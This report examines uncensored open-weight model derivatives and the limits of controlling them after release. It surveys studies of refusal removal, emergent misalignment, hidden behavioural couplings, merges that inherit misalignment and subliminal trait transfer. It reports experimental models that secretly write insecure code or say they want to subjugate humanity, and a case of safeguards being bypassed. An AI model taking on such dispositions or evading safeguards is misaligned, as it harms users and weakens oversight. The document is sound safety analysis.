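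Compliance rates varied widely among the modified models, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. If the rates follow a bell curve, about a third of such models fall below 69 percent or above 91 percent. If every model had the same true rate of 80 percent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points on 50 prompts, so at least part of the variation reflects real differences between models. The most compliant model answered nearly everything, while those based on Llama were among the least compliant.

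Model size didn't explain the differences, and Sokhansanj calls the pattern idiosyncratic. The type of request mattered more. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraud, rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent, while compliance with requests for biased content rose least.

The unmodified models also varied. A small DeepSeek model complied with 39 percent of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14 percent. With only five models in the comparison group, one unusual model can noticeably shift the baseline.

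The test also doesn't compare matched pairs of models. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 modified models clearly derive from one of the five unmodified ones. The sample also leans towards large models. Its smallest have 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in Sokhansanj's full dataset is about 8 billion. The gap between 19 and 80 percent is too wide for these problems to fully explain, but the average for the whole population may not be 80 percent.

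Like Hadley's figures, these rates measure only willingness to comply, since the user chose the aim of every prompt. Some prompts, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence, are unsafe only under Chinese law. To test whether a model tends towards harm, researchers would have to observe what it does when nobody has asked for harm, for instance whether it inserts a flaw into ordinary code or misleads a user who wants honest advice.

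### When training changes more than intended

There is stronger reason to expect unplanned changes from fine-tuning than from refusal ablation. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, with no harmful content and no attempt to remove refusals. One Llama 2 model gave harmful responses to 0.3 percent of test requests before this training and 16.1 percent after it.

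Some models that people fine-tuned for harmless purposes may therefore have weaker safeguards than their source models, and a search for "uncensored" would not find them. But Qi and colleagues measured how willing models are to comply with harmful requests, so their result doesn't show whether training can change what a model does unasked.

Training a model on a narrow bad behaviour can lead to bad behaviour across many subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

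One comparison model had learned to accept harmful requests, much as an uncensored fine-tune does. It complied with such requests far more often than the model trained on flawed code but rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions, so learning to comply was a different change from becoming broadly malicious.

In another comparison, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment disappeared, which showed that apparent intent matters. A plausible explanation is that the model learned a character along with the code, and that secretly writing unsafe code fits a malicious character while openly providing it for a class does not.

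Later experiments have reproduced the effect in much smaller open-weight models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found it in three model families and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. People make derivatives of models this size at home, so the effect doesn't require a large developer's resources.

The effect also varies with the training data, and further training can reduce it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers had models rate themselves on qualities such as being harmful or dishonest. The average rating rose from 0.043 in the original models to 0.525 after training that made them misaligned, then fell to 0.187 after training meant to correct them. Models made misaligned with trivia questions rated themselves worse (0.672)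 than those made misaligned with code (0.379). These self-ratings are only indirect evidence of how the models behave.

In the original emergent misalignment experiment, the misaligned model still answered most of the open questions normally. The misalignment also appeared in what the models wrote, which is different from planning and carrying out harm. The experiments show that a derivative can acquire a broadly bad disposition by accident, but not how many published derivatives have done so. Results from the compliance-trained comparison model suggest that most makers of uncensored models aren't causing emergent misalignment just by training away refusals. The risk is higher for anyone who trains on harmful material in which the assistant acts with bad intent.

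### Links that only later training reveals

A derivative can also behave normally after one round of training and change unexpectedly after the next. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how this can happen. Two behaviours are coupled when training a model to show one also brings out the other.

The researchers deliberately created links between unrelated habits. They invented characters, each with two unrelated habits, and trained models on 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Quanquer, loved quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. The models learned about these characters but didn't start acting like them. The researchers then trained each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the habits, such as an interest in quantum mechanics, and checked whether the model also showed the other.

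Neither step alone brought out the other habit. After both, it appeared in 23 to 93 percent of responses across three characters and two open-weight models. A model that had learned only to be enthusiastic about quantum mechanics began to say that it wanted to subjugate humanity.

The trigger was fairly specific. When the researchers instead trained the Quanquer model to like chemistry, its hostile aim appeared in 10 percent of responses, and when they trained it to like artificial intelligence, the aim didn't appear. Across all three characters, training on similar habits brought out the hidden behaviour in at most 10 percent of responses, compared with 49 to 93 percent for the matching habit in the same model. Someone who tests a model after one kind of further training could easily miss behaviour that another kind would bring out.

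Couplings can also form chains. The researchers added documents about a new character who shared the first character's second habit and also had a third. No document mentioned the first and third habits together, but training on the first still produced the third in 64 to 100 percent of responses, depending on the character. Someone could therefore read every training document separately and still not find the source of such a behaviour.

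The hidden habit can emerge without further training. When instructed to show the first habit, models that had been given the documents showed the hidden one in 45 to 56 percent of responses, while models that hadn't been given them never did. Training a model to unlearn the hidden habit prevented it from emerging, but this works only for people who already know what to look for.

These experiments show that hidden links are possible, but they don't show that such links are common. The researchers chose the habits, wrote documents to connect them, and then trained on the habit that would reveal the connection. Ordinary training data may contain weaker or rarer links. The result still matters for derivatives because people modify them repeatedly. A safety test of a source model, or of one fine-tune, can't rule out a change that appears only after someone else trains the model further.

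### What a merge inherits from its parents

Merges combine changes that different people made, so they raise the question of whether one badly behaved parent affects the result. The simplest kind of merge takes a weighted average of each weight in two models, A and B. If both come from the same source model, two lines describe the arithmetic:

merged weight = *p* × (weight in A) + (1 − *p*) × (weight in B)

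merged change from source = *p* × (change in A) + (1 − *p*) × (change in B)

Here *p* is model A's share, from 0 to 1. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the source model, 0.30 in A and 0.16 in B. An equal merge (*p* = 0.5) gives 0.23, a rise of 0.03 from the source, which is the average of A's rise of 0.10 and B's fall of 0.04. If only one parent's weight has changed, an equal merge halves that change.

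A merge that keeps half of an edit could leave refusals almost intact or remove nearly all of them, because a model's output doesn't change in proportion to changes in its weights. Many merging methods are also more complicated than averaging, and some keep selected changes from each parent at full strength, so testing is the only way to find out which behaviours a merged model has inherited.

Hammoud and colleagues (2024) ran such tests for *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* and found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with the parent models' specialist skills. The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong, because the result depends on the merging method and on each parent's share. The researchers reduced the problem by including safety examples in the data they used to choose how to combine the models.

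The kind of weight arithmetic used to merge models can also restore part of a safeguard. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, started with models that had lost some of their safety training during fine-tuning. They calculated the difference in weights between a model with safety training and one without it, then added that difference to the fine-tuned models. In one set of models, harmful responses fell from 18.6 to 5.1 percent.

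In Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a more recent study of published models, the most compliant of the 20 modified models was a merge. One of the merge's parents was also tested and refused more often. Sokhansanj suggests that merging can make a model less safe, but the merge could equally have inherited its compliance from an untested parent.

All of this work measures harmful or compliant responses, so it does not show whether a merge also inherits subtler dispositions, such as the optimism Fafuła found. A merge might also link habits that its parents learned separately, since Hahm and colleagues' models connected habits from two separate sets of documents. But they trained a single model on both sets, and merging two models that had each learned one set might not create the same link. Testing either possibility would require measuring the source model, every parent and the merge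 on the same tasks, including tasks that none of them refuse.

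## Working out how many independent kinds of model there are

Thousands of files may represent fewer independent kinds of model, since many come from similar edits to the same source models and many others are repackaged copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces one family tree on Hugging Face back to an IBM model with 18 direct descendants, 13 of which were compressed copies.

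Variety among the models strengthens the argument that at least one derivative will turn out to be dangerous, but it doesn't strengthen Christiano's argument, which relies on the models sharing a weakness. Critch's story about competing companies doesn't depend on variety, because competition would create the same pressure even if all the companies ran identical software.

### Counting families

A modified model's origin is easier to measure than its behaviour. 10a Labs traced 57 percent of modified models to Western developers and 38 percent to Chinese ones, then broke each group down by model family. Multiplying a family's share of its group by that group's share of all modified models gives the family's approximate share of the total.

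| Family | Calculation | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 52% of 57% | 30% | 0.088 |
| Qwen | 80% of 38% | 30% | 0.092 |
| Gemma | 17% of 57% | 10% | 0.009 |
| Mistral | 15% of 57% | 9% | 0.007 |

The effective number of families is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. It would be 10 for ten equal families and 1 if a single family had everything. Here the squares add up to about 0.197, so the effective number is about five.

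The family shares leave out the roughly 6 percent of repositories whose origin 10a Labs couldn't trace, mostly copies of models with custom names. The smaller families make little difference to the result, which is 5.1 if they are all tiny and 4.7 if the remaining Western models form one family and the remaining Chinese models another. A bigger problem is that the shares include repackaged copies, which makes frequently copied families look larger than their number of original edits would justify.

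Five may also be too low, because a family such as Llama includes several generations that Meta trained separately. Elsewhere, 10a Labs divides models more finely and reports that one maker modified models from 72 "base-model families" in 79 days. But most of those 72 are rare, so they add very little to an effective number.

Variety by descent has grown since 2024, mainly because Chinese developers released more models that people wanted to modify. Chinese models were the source of 1 percent of new uncensored models in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025. If Western and Chinese models were the only two kinds, the effective number of kinds would have risen from 1.02 to almost 2. The automated software that appeared in November 2025 produced many more files, but the Chinese share stayed between 43 and 51 percent.

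### What descendants inherit

Counting model families doesn't measure how similar the models within a family are. Laufer and colleagues studied this similarity across 1.86 million models by treating each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its genes. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, and two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent.

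Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. Each fine-tune would have its own set of changes, so two siblings would differ by two sets, while a parent and child would differ by only one. Siblings are probably more alike because people tend to make the same changes. For example, licences changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, and most of those changes ran in one direction, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones.

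Removing refusals could have a similar effect, since many makers are changing the same source models in the same direction. Fafuła's two ablated models both became more optimistic, although their confidence moved in opposite directions. But Laufer and colleagues compared labels, which can match for trivial reasons. The descriptions of about 30 percent of derivatives include a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some siblings may look alike only because the same software wrote their pages. The comparison also left out merges, adapters and compressed copies.

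*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 305 models from 153 organisations wrote to the same 600 questions, drawn from six standard tests. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers joined each model's lists into one long profile. They then compressed the profiles while roughly preserving the distances between them, so models with similar answers stayed close together.

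The distances revealed family relationships between models, including some undocumented ones, so a model's output reflects its ancestry. But the questions mostly test knowledge, reading and common sense, so two models could answer them alike and still differ in how readily they would deceive someone.

### From correlation to an effective number

Estimating the number of kinds from behaviour requires a different calculation. Suppose that every derivative has a score for some disposition, such as recklessness, and that any two scores have the same correlation, written ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, one derivative's score says nothing about another's. If it is 1, all the scores rise and fall together. With *N* derivatives whose scores are equally variable,

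effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of the average score. If the derivatives are independent, high and low scores tend to cancel out, and the variance of the average is the variance of one score divided by *N*. Correlated scores cancel less, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent derivatives whose average would have the same variance.

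| Number of derivatives | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5.0 |

With 1,000 derivatives, the effective number of independent models is about 91 if the correlation between two models, ρ, is 0.01, and about 5 if ρ is 0.2. For any positive ρ, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many derivatives people publish. In a large population, even a correlation that looks negligible between two models therefore makes the effective number a small fraction of the total.

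Counting families is a special case of this calculation, in which all derivatives in a family behave identically and different families have nothing in common. The effective number is then one divided by the sum of the squared family shares, or about five. Derivatives within a real family probably differ, and families probably resemble each other somewhat. With 1,000 derivatives in five equal families and a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the effective number is about 10 if there is no correlation between families, and about 3 if that correlation is 0.3.

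All of this concerns variance in average behaviour, which is easy to confuse with the number of dangerous models. Suppose that each of 1,000 derivatives has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault. The expected number of faulty derivatives is 10 regardless of the correlation. But positive correlation makes the faults more likely to occur together. For two particular derivatives, each with a chance *p* of being faulty,

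chance that both are faulty = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1 percent, this is 1 in 10,000 if the faults are independent and about 21 in 10,000 if ρ is 0.2.

The difference is larger across the whole population. If the faults are independent, the number of faulty derivatives will nearly always be between 3 and 20. With ρ at 0.2, the result depends on how the correlation arises. In one standard model, all the derivatives share the same unknown fault rate. About four times out of five, none of the 1,000 would be faulty; otherwise, an average of about 50 would be.

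### Evidence that models behave alike

Nobody has measured ρ for the dispositions of uncensored derivatives, so the evidence comes from related experiments. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed a method for making separately trained versions of a model behave differently. For comparison, they also trained five adapters on a small Qwen model and five on a small IBM model without the method, using maths problems and the same reward, so the adapters differed only in their random starting conditions.

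The researchers described each adapter by how often it used Python code, checked its own work, used mathematical notation and formatted its answers with lists and headings. On these features, the five Qwen adapters had an effective number of 1.04 and the five IBM adapters 1.03. With the new method, the numbers rose to 1.85 and 2.57 and accuracy fell by about one percentage point, but the adapters still differed mostly in presentation.

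The ordinary adapters weren't quite interchangeable, however. A simple classifier identified which of the five had written a solution 41 percent of the time for Qwen and 53 percent for the IBM model, compared with 20 percent by guessing. An effective number near 1 therefore means only that the adapters were alike on the four chosen features. The experiment is also an extreme case, because real makers use different data and methods. Its results probably apply best to people who run the same automated software on the same source model.

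Fine-tuning can also reduce variety within a model. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on answers to the World Values Survey, to make them better at answering as people from 14 countries would. They then measured how much each model's answers differed between personas from different countries. A score of zero meant that every persona answered alike, and human respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning, and all scored below 11 afterwards.

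These scores measure variety across personas within one model, so they don't give an effective number of models. But one result suggests that training on the same data made model families from different developers more alike. On a question about trusting people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of human respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models chose a minority answer, "do not trust very much", every time.

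Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Across 71 models on another, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

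On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to two models' agreement, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers. If this pattern continues, the effective number of independent kinds of model may shrink as models improve, even if the number of developers grows.

These agreement rates aren't correlations, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula. A third test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring ρ. They had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. At that level, 1,000 models would count as about 1.5 independent ones. This probably exaggerates how similar the models are, because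 any odd judgement by the human rater shows up as an error by every model.

The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had chosen independently. Five or six independent firms would leave out about 20 percent, so by this measure the 20 firms were equivalent to five or six. Some of the agreement is reasonable, since good judges should reject the same unsuitable people, but applicants whom the models misjudge can't get an interview at any of the other firms either.

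Derivatives can also become more alike by learning from each other's output. Cloud and colleagues found that a model with a preference for a particular animal could pass it on to another model through text that never mentioned the animal, an effect called subliminal learning. They could not get the trait to pass between models with different starting weights, which suggests that the effect requires shared ones.

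Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this isn't necessary but makes the effect much stronger. They trained "teacher" models to prefer an animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained "student" models on the numbers. When both came from the same small model, 97 percent of training runs gave the student a stronger preference than any comparison student had. The median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in different orders, 19 percent of runs did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

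*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that the signal partly depends on features specific to one model. It found that such signals worked less reliably on text from other models. A trait in one Llama derivative could therefore spread to others trained on its output but would probably be much weaker in a Qwen derivative. This would raise the correlation within families more than between them. Tang and colleagues' experiments used very small models and mostly harmless preferences, so they don't show how often this happens among published derivatives.

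### Evidence that models differ

Other experiments suggest that derivatives of the same source model can differ a lot. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge each other against a written set of values. Two models answer a question, and a third decides which answer fits the values better. The method calculates a trust score for each model from many such comparisons, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves.

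One comparison included a small Llama model that researchers had fine-tuned on a description of a loving character. It scored 1573 for being loving, compared with 1426 for the unmodified Llama model. The unmodified Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models scored between 1434 and 1468. Fine-tuning therefore raised the Llama model's score by 147 points, while the four unmodified models differed by at most 42.

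On this trait, a model's family would have been a poor guide to its behaviour. But the fine-tuning was meant to change the trait, and removing only refusals may change it much less. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives another reason not to treat derivatives as interchangeable. It scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and shows that fine-tunes with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can score differently on the individual kinds. Measuring only the overall rate would make these models look more similar than they are.

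A larger experiment in *EigenBench* measured the effect of users' instructions. Chang and colleagues combined five models from different developers with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). All 25 combinations judged each other for kindness. The prompted persona explained 79 percent of the variance in trust scores and the model explained 21 percent.

The 79 percent includes more than the effect of the personas alone. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's scores across its five personas, measured how much these averages differed between models, and attributed the remaining variation to persona. If the corporate persona made one model kinder and another less kind, that difference would count towards persona, even though it depends on both the model and the persona.

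The split also depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Five almost identical personas would have explained very little of the variation, and including a model trained to be cruel would have increased the share explained by the model. All five models were developers' own releases, so the result may not hold for uncensored derivatives.

### If users supply most of the variety

If prompts do explain most of the differences between derivatives in use, the number of files would be a poor measure of the variety of behaviour, because one person could instruct a model to be a cautious accountant while another told the same model to be a reckless trader. The variety would depend on how many people run the models and how differently they instruct them, which repository counts do not measure.

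This would make uncensored derivatives less distinctive as evidence for a distributed risk model. Prompts can produce at least as much variety in a commercial service with millions of users, even if it runs only one model. The derivatives would then be distinctive because no common owner can restrict the prompts, rather than because of their variety.

Prompted variety may also be shallow. A thousand personas on the same weights could share a hidden fault, such as one of the links between habits that Hahm and colleagues created. The personas might behave differently in ordinary use and still fail together when something triggers the fault. This is a reason to measure prompted variety separately from variety in the weights.

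Prompts don't always have much effect. When Hedayatian and colleagues tried to produce five styles by instruction alone, the effective number never rose above 1.11. Their models had not had the usual training in following instructions, so the result probably understates what prompts can do in a finished assistant. But results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that further training can make a finished assistant less responsive to personas. How much variety users can add may therefore depend on which derivative they choose.

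Users also don't choose their models independently. 10a Labs found that a single line of uncensored models powered 30 percent of the 1,643 applications it examined, largely because those models were easy to get through Ollama. If one kind has a 30 percent share, the effective number of kinds can't be higher than about 11, however varied the other 70 percent are. Applications often come with their own instructions too, so people who never change the defaults may share a persona as well as a model.

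### The study that is missing

No published study appears to measure dispositions across a large sample of real derivatives. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models, but only for compliance. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measures how fine-tuning weakens safeguards. Its main comparison uses nine models from one Llama lineage and five from one Qwen lineage. The researchers chose models with good public documentation, so the sample isn't representative of all models on Hugging Face.

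Research on dispositions often deliberately leaves out closely related models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement among models with agreement among people, and selected one model from each of ten series because related models might make agreement look higher than it is. That was sensible for this comparison, but estimating the number of independent kinds of model requires measuring how similar related models are.

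A better study would start with a random sample of about 300 derivatives, excluding repackaged copies. If 1 in 100 derivatives has a particular fault, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, while a sample of 20 would miss them all 82 percent of the time. For many source models, the random sample might include only one derivative, so the researchers would also need to add groups of derivatives that different people made from the same source. Wu and colleagues' profiles could help them find near-duplicates with misleading names.

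The researchers would then run a matched comparison like Fafuła's, but with several personas as well as a neutral prompt, and tasks that cover several dispositions, such as honesty, caution and willingness to cause unrequested harm. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* would be a reasonable starting point. Running its 3,202 items on 300 derivatives with five prompts each would produce about 4.8 million answers, which is feasible because many of the models are small. Installing all 300 would take about 50 hours at the ten minutes per model that Lin and colleagues reported.

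The researchers could then work out where the variation comes from, using repeated runs to separate real differences from chance.

| Main source of variation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Families | About five kinds, with new ones appearing mainly when developers release new families |
| Source models within a family | More than five kinds, but still limited by what developers release |
| Derivatives of the same source model | Makers add real variety, so the number of originals matters |
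| Prompts | Users add most of the variety, so counts of files reveal little about it |

The study should report a separate ρ for each disposition, because derivatives might be almost equally optimistic but vary widely in honesty. It should also look for rare faults that an average correlation would hide. Whenever one derivative did something seriously harmful, the researchers could give the same input to its source model, its siblings and unrelated derivatives. If only that derivative failed, the fault probably came from its maker's changes. If the whole family failed, thousands of files could have the same weakness, even if they answered ordinary questions quite differently.

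## Finding who can correct or withdraw a model after release

If a family of derivatives shared a dangerous fault, someone would have to repair or stop every running copy. A developer can do that alone when the model runs only on its own servers. But a derivative reaches a user's computer through many people and companies, each of which controls only part of its distribution.

### What a developer can do with a hosted model

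The developer of a hosted model can patch it, monitor its use, ban accounts and withdraw it. Anthropic used several of these powers in June 2026. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department restricted access to both, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

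Descriptions of the order range from a restriction on foreign nationals to a worldwide withdrawal, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* includes both in its first paragraph. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter sets the order's scope. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the US. The order therefore didn't cover an American using Fable 5 at home.

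The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The company then trained a new classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also made Fable 5 reject more harmless coding requests. Commerce allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Throughout, Anthropic could study attempts to get past the safeguards because it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, a condition it describes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

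The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. But the technical side of the order worked within hours, because one company could switch off every authorised copy.

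That wouldn't have worked for a downloadable model with the same abilities. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several found them, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published, four House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the capability that worried him. If they did, no company could switch off the copies already in circulation, even if Commerce ordered it to.

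### Patching, monitoring and recall

After releasing a model's weights, the developer can no longer patch every copy, monitor how people use the model, or recall it. People often treat these three losses as one when they describe open-weight models as beyond anyone's control. But any of these abilities can remain without the others, depending on where a copy runs.

| Where the copy runs | Who can patch it | Who can monitor its use | Who can stop it |
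|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Another company's servers | That company | That company | That company, for its own copies only |
| A private machine open to the internet | The owner | The owner, and outsiders to a limited extent | The owner |
| A private machine closed to the internet | The owner | The owner | The owner |

Some released models can still be monitored after they can no longer be recalled. SentinelLABS and Censys could detect computers running Ollama that were exposed to the internet, but detecting a machine doesn't give anyone the right or the means to change the model on it.

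A developer can still publish a corrected version of a released model, but users decide whether to install it. They have a reason to replace a model that leaks passwords or gives wrong answers, but those who chose a model because it never refuses have no reason to accept a version that does. Voluntary patching could therefore work about as well as it does for ordinary software when a fault harms the user, but hardly at all when it harms other people.

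The three losses also matter for different dangers. Monitoring helps catch a person planning an attack, patching helps when many copies share a hidden fault, and recall would matter most if models began causing harm on their own. Recall is the hardest of the three to restore. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on advanced open-weight models, treats it as impossible after release. No one can recall every copy, but companies can still withdraw the copies they run themselves.

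### Who controls each stage

| Party | What it can stop | What it cannot stop | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Downloads from its own page, and sometimes copies that break its licence | Copies that other people hold | See whether derivatives stay listed after the original disappears |
| Modifier | Downloads of its own version | Copies that others have republished | Look for the same model under other accounts |
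| Hosting site | Downloads from the site and uploads by banned accounts | Files on private computers or other sites | Compare listings from different dates |
| Redistributor | Its own supply of repackaged copies | Other people's conversions | Measure how soon new models get compressed copies |
| Registry for local programs | New installations through the registry | Models already installed | Try to install the model, and scan exposed machines |
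| Commercial reseller | Its customers' access | Published copies of the model it sells | Test the service after an announced withdrawal |
| Computing provider | Models on its own machines | Models on home computers or at rival providers | Inspect public catalogues and audit records |
| Government | Companies and people within its reach | Private copies it cannot find, and hosts abroad | Read published orders and court records |

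Only the owner of a computer can reliably stop the copy running on it, and for most derivatives nobody has a list of those owners. None of the eight can change or stop every running copy of a published derivative.

### Developers and modifiers

A developer's main means of controlling published derivatives is the licence. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives online platforms' terms, Hugging Face accepts copyright takedown notices and has a procedure for disputing them. If an uploader files a valid objection, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action.

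Copyright takedown notices are a weak tool for safety. Many open-weight licences explicitly allow people to modify and republish the model, so an uncensored derivative doesn't break their terms. Courts also have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. Even a successful notice removes only one listing, and the developer has to find the next one itself.

Modifiers can delete their own work or make people accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker found an uncensored model on Hugging Face with such conditions. These conditions may give the modifier a record of who downloaded the files, but they don't show what anyone did afterwards or stop someone who has the files from publishing them elsewhere.

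10a Labs concludes that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability", because they have an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each. But many originals could still have no copies, and deleting one of those would remove the only listed version. The number of originals with no copies would be more informative than the average.

### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hugging Face has more influence than any other party because it hosts most of the known derivatives. According to ConductAtlas, its policy prohibits content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. The company can remove or disable content and suspend or close accounts. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also describes milder measures, such as making a model less visible or restricting access to it.

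The policy doesn't prohibit removing a model's refusals. Its rule on damaging systems depends on what the content is designed to do, and novelists, security testers and criminals can all use a model without refusals. Whether a model breaks the rule therefore depends largely on how its maker describes it, and the maker can change that description in a minute without altering the weights.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It was a derivative of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that similar models were still up, including another uncensored GLM-5.3 derivative by the same maker and a third model, by someone else, that was also promoted for offensive use in its description. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

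The number of models only partly explains the inconsistency. Hugging Face's staff can't examine more than 3 million models by hand, but a simple search could find the roughly 6,500 that carried common "uncensored" tags in July, about 0.2 percent of the total. The company may be acting only when someone complains, or it may be drawing a distinction it hasn't explained.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the site opens a public discussion on a repository when a user reports it. This helps outsiders see which models people have complained about. But the discussion may disappear if the repository is removed, so anyone studying removals needs to save regular copies of the listings.

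In the other known disappearance, the redistributor with 936 repackaged copies vanished from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs treats this as a takedown but doesn't identify who removed the account, so the owner may have deleted it. This makes the case weaker evidence about enforcement than a confirmed takedown would be. 10a Labs also reports that the copies "continue to persist" elsewhere but doesn't count how many survive. Whoever removed the account, copies of the same models in other accounts would have been unaffected.

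Control of the site may be changing, because Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder". He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he didn't mention models without refusals.

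The sale could change how strictly the site applies its rules. Nvidia has more money for moderation than Hugging Face had alone, but it also sells the hardware used to run open models, so it benefits when more people run them. The sale would not give Nvidia access to files that people have already downloaded.

### Removing the three largest redistributors

Suppose that in March 2026, when 10a Labs finished collecting its data, Hugging Face had removed the three accounts that made 52 percent of the repackaged copies, and nobody had replaced them.

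| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repackaged copies listed | 8,164 | 3,959 | −52% |
| Average copies per original | 2.4 | 1.1 | −52% |
| Originals listed | 3,471 | 3,471 | None |
| Originals, merges and copies together | 12,182 | 7,977 | −35% |
| Copies already on private computers | Unknown | The same unknown number | None |

The account with 936 copies is already gone. If nothing else has changed, removing the other two accounts would take away 3,269 of the remaining 7,228 copies, or about 45 percent.

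Many models have several copies, so removing half of the copies would not make half of the models unavailable. As a rough illustration, suppose that each copy independently has a 52 percent chance of belonging to one of the three accounts. If those accounts' copies were removed, a model with two copies would have about a 27 percent chance of losing both, and a model with nine would have about a 0.3 percent chance of losing them all. Even if every copy were removed, the original would still be listed unless Hugging Face also removed it.

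The effect on new downloads could be larger than these figures suggest, at least at first. The leading redistributor served 21.5 percent of downloads in Sokhansanj's data. Its followers would have to find another source, and some might not look for one.

### Whether the concentration gives anyone real control

10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain and argues that acting there would affect more of the supply than acting against individual makers. It attributes the concentration of redistribution to semi-automated systems, public request queues and organised teams, which take some work to rebuild. A newcomer can easily convert one model but would need time to process thousands and become the account that users check first.

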